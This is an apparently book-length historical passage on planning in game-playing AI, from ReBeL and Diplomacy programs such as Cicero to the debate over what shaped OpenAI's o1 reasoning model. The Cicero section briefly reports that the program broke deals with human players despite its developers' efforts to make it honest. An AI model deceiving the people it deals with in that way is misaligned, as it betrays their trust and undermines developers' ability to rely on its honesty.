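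*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) solved this with a program called ReBeL. The paper explains the idea with a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, the player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the card the player actually has.

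Everyone can now work out the same probabilities. Suppose a player's card is equally likely to be an ace or a king, and the player announces that they would always raise with an ace and raise one time in three with a king. If the referee raises, the probability of an ace goes up to

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4

The original game and the referee version are strategically identical, provided the players know each other's strategies. But the referee version has no private information. Each position consists of the public record of play and 104 probabilities, one for each card each player might hold. Brown and colleagues call such a position a public belief state, and in a two-player zero-sum game it has a single value. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process* (2026) argues that a simpler input would fail because a network given only the public actions would be estimating a value that isn't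 well defined, while one given a private card would be using information the opponent can't take into account.

ReBeL learns by playing against itself. From the current belief state, it looks a few actions ahead and runs CFR, with a network estimating the values at the leaves. As CFR changes the strategies, the beliefs at the leaves change too, so the network estimates the leaf values again on each iteration. ReBeL then stores the value computed for the starting belief state as a training example, moves to one of the leaves and repeats the process until the hand ends.

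In chess or Go, players can see the whole position, so each belief puts all its probability on that position. The belief state is therefore the position itself, and ReBeL's network learns one value for it, as AlphaZero's does. The training loop is also much the same. The main difference is the search, since ReBeL uses an algorithm such as CFR to a fixed depth and AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search.

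A real opponent doesn't announce a strategy, and a program that relies on an estimate of it can become predictable. In the version of rock-paper-scissors where scissors doubles the stakes, CFR might estimate player one's strategy as 40.01% rock, 39.99% paper and 20% scissors. If player two trusts this estimate, the best reply is always paper, and player one can anticipate that and throw scissors every time. ReBeL avoids this by taking its beliefs from a randomly chosen iteration of CFR. It might always play rock with one iteration and always play paper with another, but Brown and colleagues proved that its average strategy approaches an equilibrium when the network is accurate.

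ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 165 mbb per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard error of 69. Kim had lost to Libratus by only 29 mbb per hand, the smallest loss among the four professionals who played it, but both results are too uncertain to show that ReBeL was stronger than Libratus. ReBeL beat an older program, BabyTartanian8, by 9 mbb per hand, while Libratus beat it by 63. ReBeL's advantage was that it needed less poker knowledge from its developers, though they still used what they knew about typical bet sizes to limit it to at most nine actions at a time.

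This generality required a lot of computing power. ReBeL used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate training data, whereas Pluribus had computed its blueprint on a single server. ReBeL also worked outside poker, coming close to an equilibrium in small versions of Liar's Dice, a bluffing game. Its guarantees cover only two-player zero-sum games.

### When there are too many hidden possibilities

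ReBeL's network needs a probability for every private hand. That is manageable in two-player Texas hold'em, because a player's two cards can form only 52 × 51 / 2 = 1,326 hands. Brown told Latent Space that at a six-player table a program has to track five times as many, one set for each opponent.

In Omaha, a form of poker with four private cards, the number of hands rises to 270,725. Brown's extreme example was Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces whose identities the opponent can't see. He put the number of possible states at close to 40 factorial, or about 10⁴⁸. That figure treats every piece as different, but each player has several identical pieces, including eight scouts and six bombs, so the number of distinct arrangements is nearer 10³³. No program could list that many, let alone feed a probability for each into a network.

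*Learned Belief Search* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reduced the problem by replacing the exact list of possibilities with a network that approximates it. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Fickinger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) addressed a related difficulty, the number of strategies a search has to compare. For the earlier Hanabi method with two searchers, looking two moves ahead would have meant comparing about 20²⁰ joint policies. Fickinger and colleagues instead retrained the blueprint network briefly during the game, using reinforcement learning on the current situation. One version looked three moves ahead in 88 seconds per move. The approach beat the earlier search, with the largest gain in a harder form of Hanabi with fewer hints.

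Brown noted that the limit applies to poker-style search but not to reinforcement learning without search, which doesn't have to list the hidden states. Poker-style search had worked well with 1,326 hands, but it was therefore least usable in games with the most hidden states.

### Why self-play fails with human partners

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, who move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and try to control 18 of its 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. One player's unit can support another player's attack, so players need allies, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. In the full game they negotiate between turns. Researchers began with the "no-press" version, which bans talking.

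Brown told Latent Space that he first approached Diplomacy the way he had approached poker, by trying to compute an equilibrium and play it. This failed because Diplomacy, like the ring game, has many equilibria, and a program has to play the same one as its partners. For example, driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, so self-driving cars trained only with each other could settle on the left and would then crash in a country that drives on the right.

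*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) made the same point about language, arguing that programs that learn to communicate through self-play would almost certainly not invent English, however much computing power they had.

DORA, an earlier program, combined self-play and search without using any human games. It was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, where the other player is only an opponent. In a tournament of the seven-player game, where it played against six people at a time, it averaged 13% of the points, less than an equal share of 14.3%. It ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who had played at least five games.

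### piKL

The researchers' solution was to keep the search close to human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, trained a network to imitate the moves in human games and called it the anchor policy. Their planning method, piKL, gives each player *i* this objective:

*U*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = *u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ *D*(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ)

Here πᵢ is the player's strategy, π₋ᵢ the other players' strategies, *u*ᵢ the expected score and τᵢ the anchor policy. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

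*D*(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*) / τ(*a*)), summed over the actions *a*

The penalty is zero when the strategy matches the anchor and grows as the strategy puts more weight on moves that people rarely make. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. Developers of language models use a similar penalty in training.

If the other players' strategies stay fixed, the best strategy under this objective chooses each action in proportion to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is the action's expected score. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10% of the time, but B would earn an extra tenth of the points. The planner picks B 11% of the time with λ at 1, 23% of the time with λ at 0.1, and almost always with λ at 0.01. It can therefore depart from what people usually do, but only when the gain is large enough relative to λ.

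In Diplomacy, the search looked one turn ahead. It drew up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from the imitation network and used another network to estimate the outcome of each combination. It then found a strategy with a modified version of hedge, an algorithm closely related to regret matching. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much against copies of that network.

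Jacob and colleagues also tested the programs in a mixed pool of eight. The imitation network averaged 7.9% of the points without search. Ordinary regret-matching search raised this to 31.3%, and piKL with a small penalty reached 32.9%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points or less, so the difference between the two search methods could be chance. Almost all the improvement against other programs came from adding search, and the evidence for the penalty comes from play with people.

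Bakhtin and colleagues then used piKL in self-play training as well as during play. Their program, Diplodocus, modeled the other players with penalties of various sizes but used a very small one for itself. It therefore predicted that others would play much like people, and searched for the strongest response.

In the tournament with DORA, which had 62 human players and 200 games, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%. They ranked first and third, with a human second. Each average had a standard error of four points, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that the results don't show Diplodocus was better than the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much clearer.

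Starting from human play wasn't enough to close that gap. In another test against a mix of programs, a version that began with networks trained on human games and then learned by ordinary self-play averaged 15%, while Diplodocus averaged 28% to 29%. Without the penalty, programs drifted away from human play during training.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) returned to the problem that the first Hanabi work had left open. It used piKL to model players of different skill levels, then trained a program to play well with them.

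### Cicero

Cicero played the full game of Diplomacy, including negotiation. It inferred what the other players believed and intended from the board and its conversations, and a planner based on piKL chose its orders. A language model then wrote messages to suit the plan. For example, if the planner chose a joint attack with France, the language model received those orders and wrote to France to propose the attack.

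Brown told Latent Space that tying Cicero's messages to concrete actions made it easier to steer and interpret, which appealed to AI safety researchers. But *AI Deception* (2023) documented deals that Cicero broke despite its developers' efforts to make it honest.

Meta's team reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. Its average score was more than double that of the human players, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. This is a weaker result than Pluribus's win against a table of professionals, because a league includes players of very different abilities.

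The league result also can't show how much of Cicero's success came from planning rather than talking. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues examined this in *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), using about two dozen further games with people. Cicero consistently outplayed the human players but was poor at persuasion and deception, and the researchers concluded that it relied on strategy. This suggests that much of its strength came from the planner, though they did not test Cicero without it.

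Cicero was the first of these programs to combine game search with a language model, which makes it the most obvious step between Pluribus and o1. It planned by comparing military orders, whose effects follow from the rules of Diplomacy, and used the language model to put the plan into words, whereas o1's language model plans in the text it writes.

### What planning had achieved by the end of 2022

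Planning during play had improved results in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy wherever researchers compared the same policy with and without a suitable search. The benefit extended beyond purely competitive games and beyond poker's way of hiding information.

Some of the methods were also used in more than one game. Jacob and colleagues found that search that stayed close to human play worked in chess, Go and Hanabi as well as Diplomacy. In chess and Go, it won more than 85% of games against the imitation network without search. Schmid and colleagues (2023), in *Student of Games*, later used public belief states in a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information.

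None of these planners, however, could be used on a different kind of problem without changes. Each needed exact rules for simulating the result of an action, a way to score that result, and policies or networks made for its game. A request to explain a proof or repair a program doesn't come with a list of legal moves or a simulator that shows the result of each sentence.

Brown later saw this as a reason to change direction. He told Latent Space that researchers might extend poker-style search to Stratego or the card game Magic: The Gathering, but that doing so would not make language models superhuman at competitive programming. He thought general reasoning was more valuable to work on, and expected that a model good enough at it would one day play such games without a planner built for them.

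## The case that poker research shaped o1

By early 2023, Brown wanted one method that would let an AI system use extra computation on any problem, and he thought language models needed it most. The case for poker's influence on o1 depends on where he got this idea and what he did with it at OpenAI.

### The lesson of a lost match

Two interviews from February 2023, when Brown still worked at Meta, contain most of the argument. In the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans* (2023), he traced the idea to Claudico's defeat in 2015. His group had trained the program for two months on about a thousand processors, but it acted instantly during play. The professionals had also prepared in advance, but they stopped to think in difficult spots, sometimes for five seconds and sometimes for a minute. Brown wondered whether his program needed to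 do the same. After the match he estimated how much search would have helped, and by comparison his first three years of doctoral work looked to him like "just a footnote".

He had spent those years giving each program more card buckets than the last. He compared the number of buckets to the number of parameters in a neural network, the values that training adjusts. He saw language model developers putting their effort into training, as he had before 2015. He gave the figures in this table in the two interviews.

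| | Poker programs before the 2015 match | Language models in early 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What developers scaled up | Buckets, from 5,000 to 30,000 to 90,000 | Training and number of parameters |
| Cost of training | Two months on about 1,000 processors | About $50 million |
| Computation for each decision or answer | Almost none | A fixed amount, costing about a penny |

Brown also thought that training would soon become too expensive to keep scaling. He told No Priors that a $500 million model was likely within a year or two and that a government or a very large company might pay for a $5 billion one, but that $100 billion was unrealistic. Spending more on each answer was another way to improve models. A week later he told Imbue that the methods for doing this in poker and Go were still "relatively domain specific", and that a truly general one could bring huge gains.

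AlphaGo also owed much of its strength to search during play, so a researcher could have drawn the same lesson from Go. But Brown's work on poker and Diplomacy gave him less reason to assume that the Go method, Monte Carlo tree search, would carry over to language. He told No Priors that people underestimate how specialised the method is because it works in both chess and Go, the classic test games. It doesn't work in poker or Diplomacy, and he had used a different kind of planner in each. He said he cared about reaching a general system and wasn't committed to any technique for getting there.

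Brown did mention chain of thought as one possible starting point. Adding "let's think step by step" to a request makes a language model write out its reasoning, and Brown was struck by how well such a simple trick worked. But he thought the model was only reproducing the kinds of reasoning that people had written, and asked whether a system could improve on that reasoning at each step. He suggested theorem proving and programming as good areas for this work. OpenAI later trained o1 to write better chains of thought, and o1's largest gains came in mathematics and programming.

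The resemblance is suggestive, but Brown was deliberately vague about the method and called it "the trillion dollar question". He also said that AI researchers in general saw reasoning as a serious weakness of language models, but he had an unusual reason to expect large gains from solving the problem.

### What he argued for at OpenAI

When Brown announced in mid-2023 that he was joining OpenAI, he said he would try to generalize the methods from his work on games. That October, his biography for a talk at Stanford described his research as "multi-step reasoning and self-play in language models". OpenAI's announcement of o1 covers reasoning at length but doesn't mention self-play, so of these two interests, only reasoning is clearly part of the model.

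The main account of what happened in between is *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, a podcast interview by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, recorded shortly after o1's release in 2024. Brown recalled arriving with the observation that ChatGPT "doesn't really think before responding", whereas game programs did much better when they had time to think. He added that making a language model think for longer was much harder than saying it should.

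Hunter Lightman thought this was too modest. Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make language models better at mathematics. He said his early one-to-one meetings with Brown were all about test-time compute, and Brown asked several times during the project, "Why don't we let the model think for longer?" Each time the team tried it, the model improved, and Brown looked at his colleagues as if he couldn't believe they hadn't done it already.

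Lightman is the most useful witness for Brown's influence. He came from language-model research, admitted he had started with less confidence than Brown, and had no poker work to defend. Still, he told the story as a joke while promoting a new product, with Brown laughing beside him, and people tend to tidy up stories told that way.

He also didn't explain what the team changed when it let the model think for longer. The researchers may have raised the limit on how much a finished model could write, which would reveal what it could already do. Or they may have let the model write more during training, which could teach it something new.

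### Backtracking

The team wanted its models to notice mistakes and try another approach, which the researchers called backtracking. For example, someone looking for two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21 might try 4 and 6, get 24, and go back to try 3 and 7.

In a tree search, the programmer writes the rule for returning to an earlier branch. A language model can't delete anything it has written, so to backtrack it has to write that the last attempt failed and start again. Lightman had waited a long time to see a model do this and had come to doubt that he ever would.

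Brown told Sequoia Capital that he and his colleagues tried various ideas for producing this behaviour and discussed it many times. They eventually decided to let the model think for longer "at least as a baseline", a simple method to compare with more elaborate ones. Backtracking and self-correction then appeared almost by themselves.

Lightman remembered a newly trained model that did better on mathematics tests than any of the special-purpose systems his group had built. When the researchers read its chains of thought, they found that when it got stuck, it stopped, wrote that something was wrong and reconsidered its approach. He said this was when he became much more confident in the project.

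Brown believed that he and Lightman were describing roughly the same period, but they emphasised different causes. Brown credited the extra thinking time, while Lightman spoke of a model trained with a particular method and "a bunch of fixes and changes". Both may be right, since reinforcement learning can reward a chain of thought that recovers from a mistake, but only if the model has enough room left to recover. OpenAI hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of a longer chain of thought from the effect of training.

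This episode supports the case for Brown's influence, because the simple step that worked was the one he had been recommending. It also shows how far o1 had moved from his hand-designed poker search, since the team found that the model could learn to backtrack on its own.

Brown told Sequoia Capital that longer thinking helps most when an answer is hard to find but easy to check, an explanation that doesn't come from poker either. Someone can try many ways of filling in a Sudoku grid and will know when one is right, but a person who never learned the capital of Bhutan can't work it out by thinking longer.

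Nobody can check a poker bet the way they can check a finished Sudoku, because the bet's value depends on how opponents would respond and on what the player would have done with other cards. So although extra computation helped both the poker programs and o1, it may have helped them for different reasons.

### Data efficiency or test-time compute

Many of Brown's colleagues at OpenAI also wanted to combine reinforcement learning with language models, but for a different reason, he told Latent Space in June 2025. They expected to run short of training data before computing power, and hoped reinforcement learning would let models learn more from the data they had. Brown agreed that it did. But in poker, Hanabi and Diplomacy, he had seen thinking before acting improve performance as much as an enormous increase in model size would, and he saw test-time compute as another quantity to scale.

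The two views could lead to different experiments. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems when it writes 500 words and 70% when it writes 5,000. A researcher who mainly wants to save data might see a tenfold increase in running costs and go back to short answers. A researcher who has seen search greatly improve a poker program would be more likely to try 50,000 words.

If most of the team started with the first view, the poker research could have changed the project's direction even though nobody reused a poker algorithm. This is the most plausible way it could have mattered.

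Brown held his side of the disagreement before he joined OpenAI. On the No Priors podcast in February 2023, he was asked whether AI developers would run out of data. He answered that data was probably not the bottleneck and that the cost of training would be.

The evidence for his colleagues' side is weaker, because it comes from Brown's own description. In the same 2023 answer, he said the AI researchers he had talked to were less worried about data than people might think. OpenAI's researchers may have been an exception, or the worry may have grown later that year, but Brown may also remember the disagreement as sharper than it was. Lightman's story partly supports him, since it implies that the team didn't always think of longer reasoning until Brown asked for it.

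In the end, OpenAI claimed both benefits, since its announcement of o1 also called the training process highly data-efficient.

According to Brown, colleagues kept disagreeing even after the approach began to work. He told Latent Space that he saw conclusive signs of success in October or November 2023. OpenAI was smaller then and had less computing power, so expanding the work on reasoning meant taking resources from other projects. Some people doubted that the results mattered or that they would extend to other kinds of problems.

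One researcher who knew about the work left for a competing laboratory before the announcement, still thinking OpenAI was overrating it. The researcher reconsidered after o1 came out and the new laboratory changed its research agenda in response. If people could see the early results and remain unimpressed, a colleague who kept arguing for them could have made a difference. Brown, however, credited OpenAI as a company with the decision to invest, and in the Sequoia interview he mentioned its leadership in particular.

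### How Brown has told the story since

In *Parables on the Power of Planning in AI*, a lecture at the University of Washington in May 2024, Brown (2024) presented search and planning as key to AI's successes in poker, Go and Diplomacy. According to the abstract, the lecture would end with ways of using this research to improve machine learning models more broadly. Brown gave it almost four months before the release of o1-preview. But by his own account he had already known for about half a year that the reasoning approach worked, so the lecture isn't a prediction in the way the 2023 interviews are.

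In his Stanford lecture of May 2026, Brown goes from poker and Go to chain-of-thought prompting, majority voting and o1. He then explains GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with it. The algorithm sampled 16 answers to each question, and the model's answers became longer and more accurate over the course of training. Brown uses poker and Go to explain why he asked his research question, but the methods that answer it come from work on language models.

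Brown has also kept to his view of test-time compute now that reasoning models are common. In a 2026 interview, The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, interviewer Francois Chaubard summed up Brown's outlook as next-word prediction plus training on problems whose answers are easy to check. Brown replied that this left out inference compute, which he said the field still underestimates. He added that giving a reasoning model a single test score makes little sense when the score depends on how much computation the model uses.

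The same interview helps explain why he holds the view so firmly. Early in 2016 he decided how to beat the professionals, then spent a year working almost nonstop on Libratus. His group couldn't afford to hire professionals to test the program, so he went into the match without knowing whether people would find its weaknesses. He felt his whole career depended on the result.

### Researchers who moved from games to reasoning

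Brown came to poker through game theory. After two years in algorithmic trading, he worked at the Federal Reserve and planned to do a doctorate in economics. He told No Priors that he chose computer science instead, partly because much of the most exciting work in game theory was happening there. When he started his doctorate in 2012, a professor was looking for someone to work on poker.

Like Brown, Alexander Wei moved from game-playing programs to OpenAI's reasoning models. Wei helped develop Cicero, and later worked on o1 and on the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Brown's slides, that model spent hours thinking, compared with seconds for o1.

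Wei's career is weaker evidence of poker research's influence on o1 than it may seem. Cicero involved both language models and game playing, and his experience with either could have prepared him for o1. His move shows that people went from one field to the other, but not which ideas they took with them.

Poker was one of several kinds of experience on the o1 team. Of Brown's fellow guests on the Sequoia podcast, Lightman had worked on language models and mathematics, and Ilge Akkaya had joined OpenAI's robotics team five and a half years earlier, when she thought robotics was the way to general AI.

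### What the testimony establishes

The interviews of February 2023 show that, before he joined OpenAI, Brown had drawn a lesson about test-time compute from poker and wanted to apply it to language models. Lightman's account makes it likely that Brown then pressed the idea on the o1 team and that the model improved when the team followed his advice.

Lightman didn't mention poker, however. Brown made the link between his advice and his poker research, and someone who had learned the same lesson from Go could have given the same advice. When Sequoia Capital asked Brown what o1 owed to his work on games, he began with AlphaGo and brought up poker only as a game in which AlphaGo's search method doesn't work.

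The testimony also leaves open what the team would have done without him. Longer thinking was simple to try, and the researchers already wanted the behaviour it produced. Someone else might have suggested it a few weeks later, or the team might have favoured more elaborate ideas for much longer.

Brown joined OpenAI in mid-2023 and saw conclusive results by October or November, though he had expected the problem to take a long time. His advice may have been what the project lacked, or OpenAI may already have done most of the work before he arrived; the dates fit either explanation. Brown told Latent Space that earlier research by Sutskever and others at OpenAI had produced much of what the reasoning models were built on.

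## The case that o1 came from language-model research and Go

When Brown arrived at OpenAI, the earlier research he credited had been under way for at least two years. Researchers there were trying to make language models reason, mostly on mathematics problems, and several of them went on to lead o1. In the rival account, o1 grew out of that work and would have done so without poker. Researchers could also have found evidence in Go that more thinking time improves performance.

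### What OpenAI had started before Brown joined

In late 2021, while still at Meta, Brown had a meal with Sutskever, who asked when he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Brown told Latent Space that he had thought it was a long way off because language models had no general way to reason. Sutskever agreed that something was missing but thought it might not be that hard to find. Brown didn't know that Sutskever and others at OpenAI were already working on the problem using reinforcement learning.

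After joining OpenAI, Brown saw internal documents showing what Sutskever had been thinking in 2021, 2022 and earlier, and was impressed by how clearly Sutskever had seen what was needed. This is only Brown's recollection, but he has little reason to invent it, since he is crediting a colleague with foresight he says he lacked himself.

Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, gives similar dates. In Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, he recalled that OpenAI was beginning to experiment with test-time compute around 2020, when it had just trained GPT-3, and that work on reasoning started in earnest in 2021. His explanation for that work, which doesn't involve games, is that people usually publish their conclusions and leave out most of the thinking that led to them. A model trained on published text therefore sees few examples of thinking, and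 would have to learn for itself which chains of thought lead to good answers. McGrew was one of the executives in charge of o1, so he has an interest in OpenAI's reputation for foresight, but none in whether the idea came from poker or from language models.

Sutskever had also published on machine reasoning. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (2020), Stanislas Polu and Sutskever trained a language model to suggest steps in formal proofs, which a computer can check. They also trained it to estimate which unfinished goals it was likely to prove. A search program assembled the steps into complete proofs. The system proved 56% of a held-out set of theorems, compared with 21% for the best earlier system.

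The hosts of Latent Space mentioned an unconfirmed rumour that Sutskever's 2021 project was called GPT-Zero and explored test-time compute. Brown didn't confirm it when they raised it with him. The name resembles AlphaGo Zero, which would fit the theory that o1 came from Go, but a rumoured code name is weak evidence.

### Verifiers

In *Learning Powerful Models* (2025), Łukasz Kaiser described what pushed OpenAI's researchers towards reasoning. Kaiser was one of o1's leaders and had helped invent the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Some time between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, he and his colleagues saw that models were solving about 35% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. By extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need hundreds of trillions of parameters to reach 60%. GPT-3 had 175 billion, and the internet didn't contain enough text to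 train a model more than a thousand times larger.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had created GSM8K for an OpenAI paper, *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, which offered one way around the difficulty. They trained a model to write solutions and had it write 100 for each training problem. They marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, then used the marks to train a second model, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. On a new problem, the first model wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose the one it rated highest.

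A 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier did slightly better than a 175-billion-parameter model that answered once. Cobbe and colleagues compared the gain to making the model about 30 times bigger. Brown made the same kind of comparison for search in poker, though his figure is far larger, at 1,000 to 100,000 times. So two years before Brown arrived, OpenAI's researchers had already measured how far test-time compute could replace model size in language models.

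"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" used the term "test time compute" for an experiment that varied the number of solutions generated per problem. Accuracy rose up to about 400 solutions and then fell, because a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly.

Marking solutions only by their final answers also gives credit to faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. A student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) addressed this with process supervision, which marks each step of the reasoning. People labelled about 800,000 steps, and the researchers trained a verifier to estimate the probability that each step was correct. The verifier scored a solution by multiplying these probabilities. Three steps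 rated 0.9 each give a score of 0.73, but if one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08.

Lightman and colleagues tested the verifier on MATH, a set of competition problems, by having it choose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. A verifier trained only on final answers scored 72.4%, and taking the most common answer scored 69.6%.

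The paper came out at the end of May 2023, shortly before Brown's move. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used process supervision to train o1, but it did use the basic method of the 2021 paper when it ranked 1,000 of o1's answers with a learned scoring function.

### Chains of thought, voting and STaR

Researchers outside OpenAI were publishing related methods at the same time. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a Google paper, put eight problems with written-out solutions before each new question. The model then wrote out its own working in the same format. This raised the GSM8K score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 18% to 57% without further training.

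Small models gained almost nothing from it, which fits what Brown told Latent Space about GPT-2.

Majority voting, which takes the most common of many answers, builds on chains of thought. If 40 of 100 attempts reach the right answer and the other 60 are scattered over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer wins the vote. But if a model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more attempts only make the wrong result more certain, so the gain from adding attempts levels off, as it did for Minerva, another Google model.

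Chain-of-thought prompting and voting leave the model itself unchanged. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained it on its own reasoning, in *STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning*. Their method repeats a short cycle:

1. The model writes a chain of thought and an answer for every question in a training set.
2. The researchers keep the chains that led to correct answers.
3. For the other questions, they show the model the correct answer as a hint and ask for reasoning that leads to it, again keeping only the attempts that succeed.
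4. They train the original model on everything they have kept, then start again with the improved model.

STaR brought a 6-billion-parameter model to 72.5% on a test of common-sense questions. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, trained to answer directly, scored 73%.

STaR, published before o1, is close to what OpenAI's researchers have said about training reasoning models. In Kaiser's description, the model works on a problem, a checker decides whether the answer is correct, and training reinforces the reasoning that produced correct answers. Reinforcement learning can also make failed reasoning less likely, whereas STaR mostly discards it. Still, a researcher could work out the outline of o1's training from STaR without knowing anything about poker.

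### How AlphaGo searched

A Go player often has more than 200 legal moves, so no program can examine every continuation. AlphaGo used two networks to decide where to look. The policy network gave each move a probability, based on how likely a strong player was to choose it, and the value network estimated who was winning. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) combined them by repeating four steps thousands of times:

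1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising move at each point until reaching a position that isn't in the tree yet.
2. Add that position to the tree and use the policy network to give its moves their starting probabilities.
3. Estimate the position's value.
4. Go back along the path and update the average value and visit count of every move on it.

AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, combined the two networks into one. In simplified form, it picked the move *a* with the highest score in the first step, where the score is

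*Q*(*a*) + *c* × *P*(*a*) × √*N* / (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q*(*a*) is the move's average value so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. *P*(*a*) is the network's probability for the move, *N*(*a*) is the number of visits to it, *N* is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and *c* sets how much the program explores.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the program has looked at move A eight times and move B once. A has a probability of 0.7 and an average value of 0.1, so its score is 0.1 + 0.7 × 3/9, or about 0.33. B has a probability of 0.3 and an average value of 0, so its score is 0.3 × 3/2, or 0.45. The program therefore looks at B again, even though A has the higher average value. If the second look finds a position worth 0.8, B's average rises to 0.4 and the program will keep returning to it. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has looked at most.

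In *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the effect of search on AlphaGo Zero's playing strength in Elo points. A 400-point lead means roughly ten wins for every loss.

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| The version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

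Without search, AlphaGo Zero lost more than 2,000 rating points and fell well below the version that had beaten Lee. Even the lower rating depended on search, because the network had learned by imitating moves that search had chosen during self-play. STaR similarly trains a model on the best of its own attempts.

### Why Go is the stronger precedent

Brown himself has argued much of this case. He called AlphaGo "the classic example" of a program that gained from thinking time. He told Sequoia Capital that it took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top human players if it had to act instantly. He thought people at the time underappreciated this.

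AlphaGo also resembles o1 more closely than Libratus or Pluribus does. Its developers first trained it on human games, which Libratus and Pluribus never learned from. Brown told Latent Space that this training corresponds to pre-training a language model on text from the internet. AlphaGo's developers then added large-scale computation during play, similar to the computation that reasoning models do before answering.

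The lesson from Go also reached far more people. DeepMind estimated that over 200 million people watched the Lee Sedol match, while few people outside poker and AI research had heard of Claudico. Before Google released its language model Gemini, DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said it would combine "some of the strengths of AlphaGo-type systems" with the abilities of large language models, according to *Possible OpenAI’s Q\* breakthrough and DeepMind’s AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs*. Ioannis Antonoglou, who helped build AlphaGo, said in Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou* that he learned from AlphaGo that combining scale with planning brings breakthroughs.

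OpenAI also had a more direct link to Go. Sutskever co-wrote the 2016 paper that introduced AlphaGo, so he didn't need to learn about search from a poker researcher.

But the popularity of the Go result is also a problem for this account. By early 2023, AI researchers had known about AlphaGo for seven years, yet ChatGPT still answered immediately. Either someone had to argue for applying the lesson, or language models had only just become good enough to use it.

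Brown suggested to Sequoia Capital that researchers had taken the wrong lesson from Go. AlphaZero, which learned without human games, outperformed AlphaGo, and many people came to see human data as an impurity. He thought this was partly why most of the field overlooked the GPT approach of training on huge amounts of text. After GPT-3 succeeded without reinforcement learning, many researchers lost faith in that method, but o1 needed both reinforcement learning and large-scale training on text.

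### Who made o1

OpenAI's credits for o1 list 21 foundational research contributors and seven research leaders, with Jerry Tworek in overall charge. Many of them had worked on the methods described above.

| Earlier work | Foundational contributors to o1 | Leaders of o1 | Others on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Sutskever | | |
| Verifiers (2021) | Cobbe, Kosaraju | Chen, Kaiser, Tworek | Bavarian, Hesse |
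| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | Jason Wei | | |
| Minerva (2022) | | | Dohan |
| Process supervision (2023) | Cobbe, Kosaraju, Lightman, Sutskever | | Baker |
| Libratus and Pluribus (2017, 2019) | Brown | | |
| Cicero (2022) | Brown | | Lerer, Alexander Wei |

Seven of the 28 foundational contributors and leaders co-wrote OpenAI's papers on verifiers or process supervision. Brown is the only one of the 28 who built Libratus or Pluribus. Adam Lerer, who led the Hanabi search research, and Alexander Wei appear further down the list. Wei came from Diplomacy research but later worked on mathematics at OpenAI, telling Scientific American that he was on a team called MathGen.

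Tworek's career shows the same continuity. He joined OpenAI in 2019, when it had about 30 employees, and worked on the reasoning research known first as Q\*, then as Strawberry and finally as o1. The Decoder reported this in *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, an article about an interview he gave in 2026 after leaving the company.

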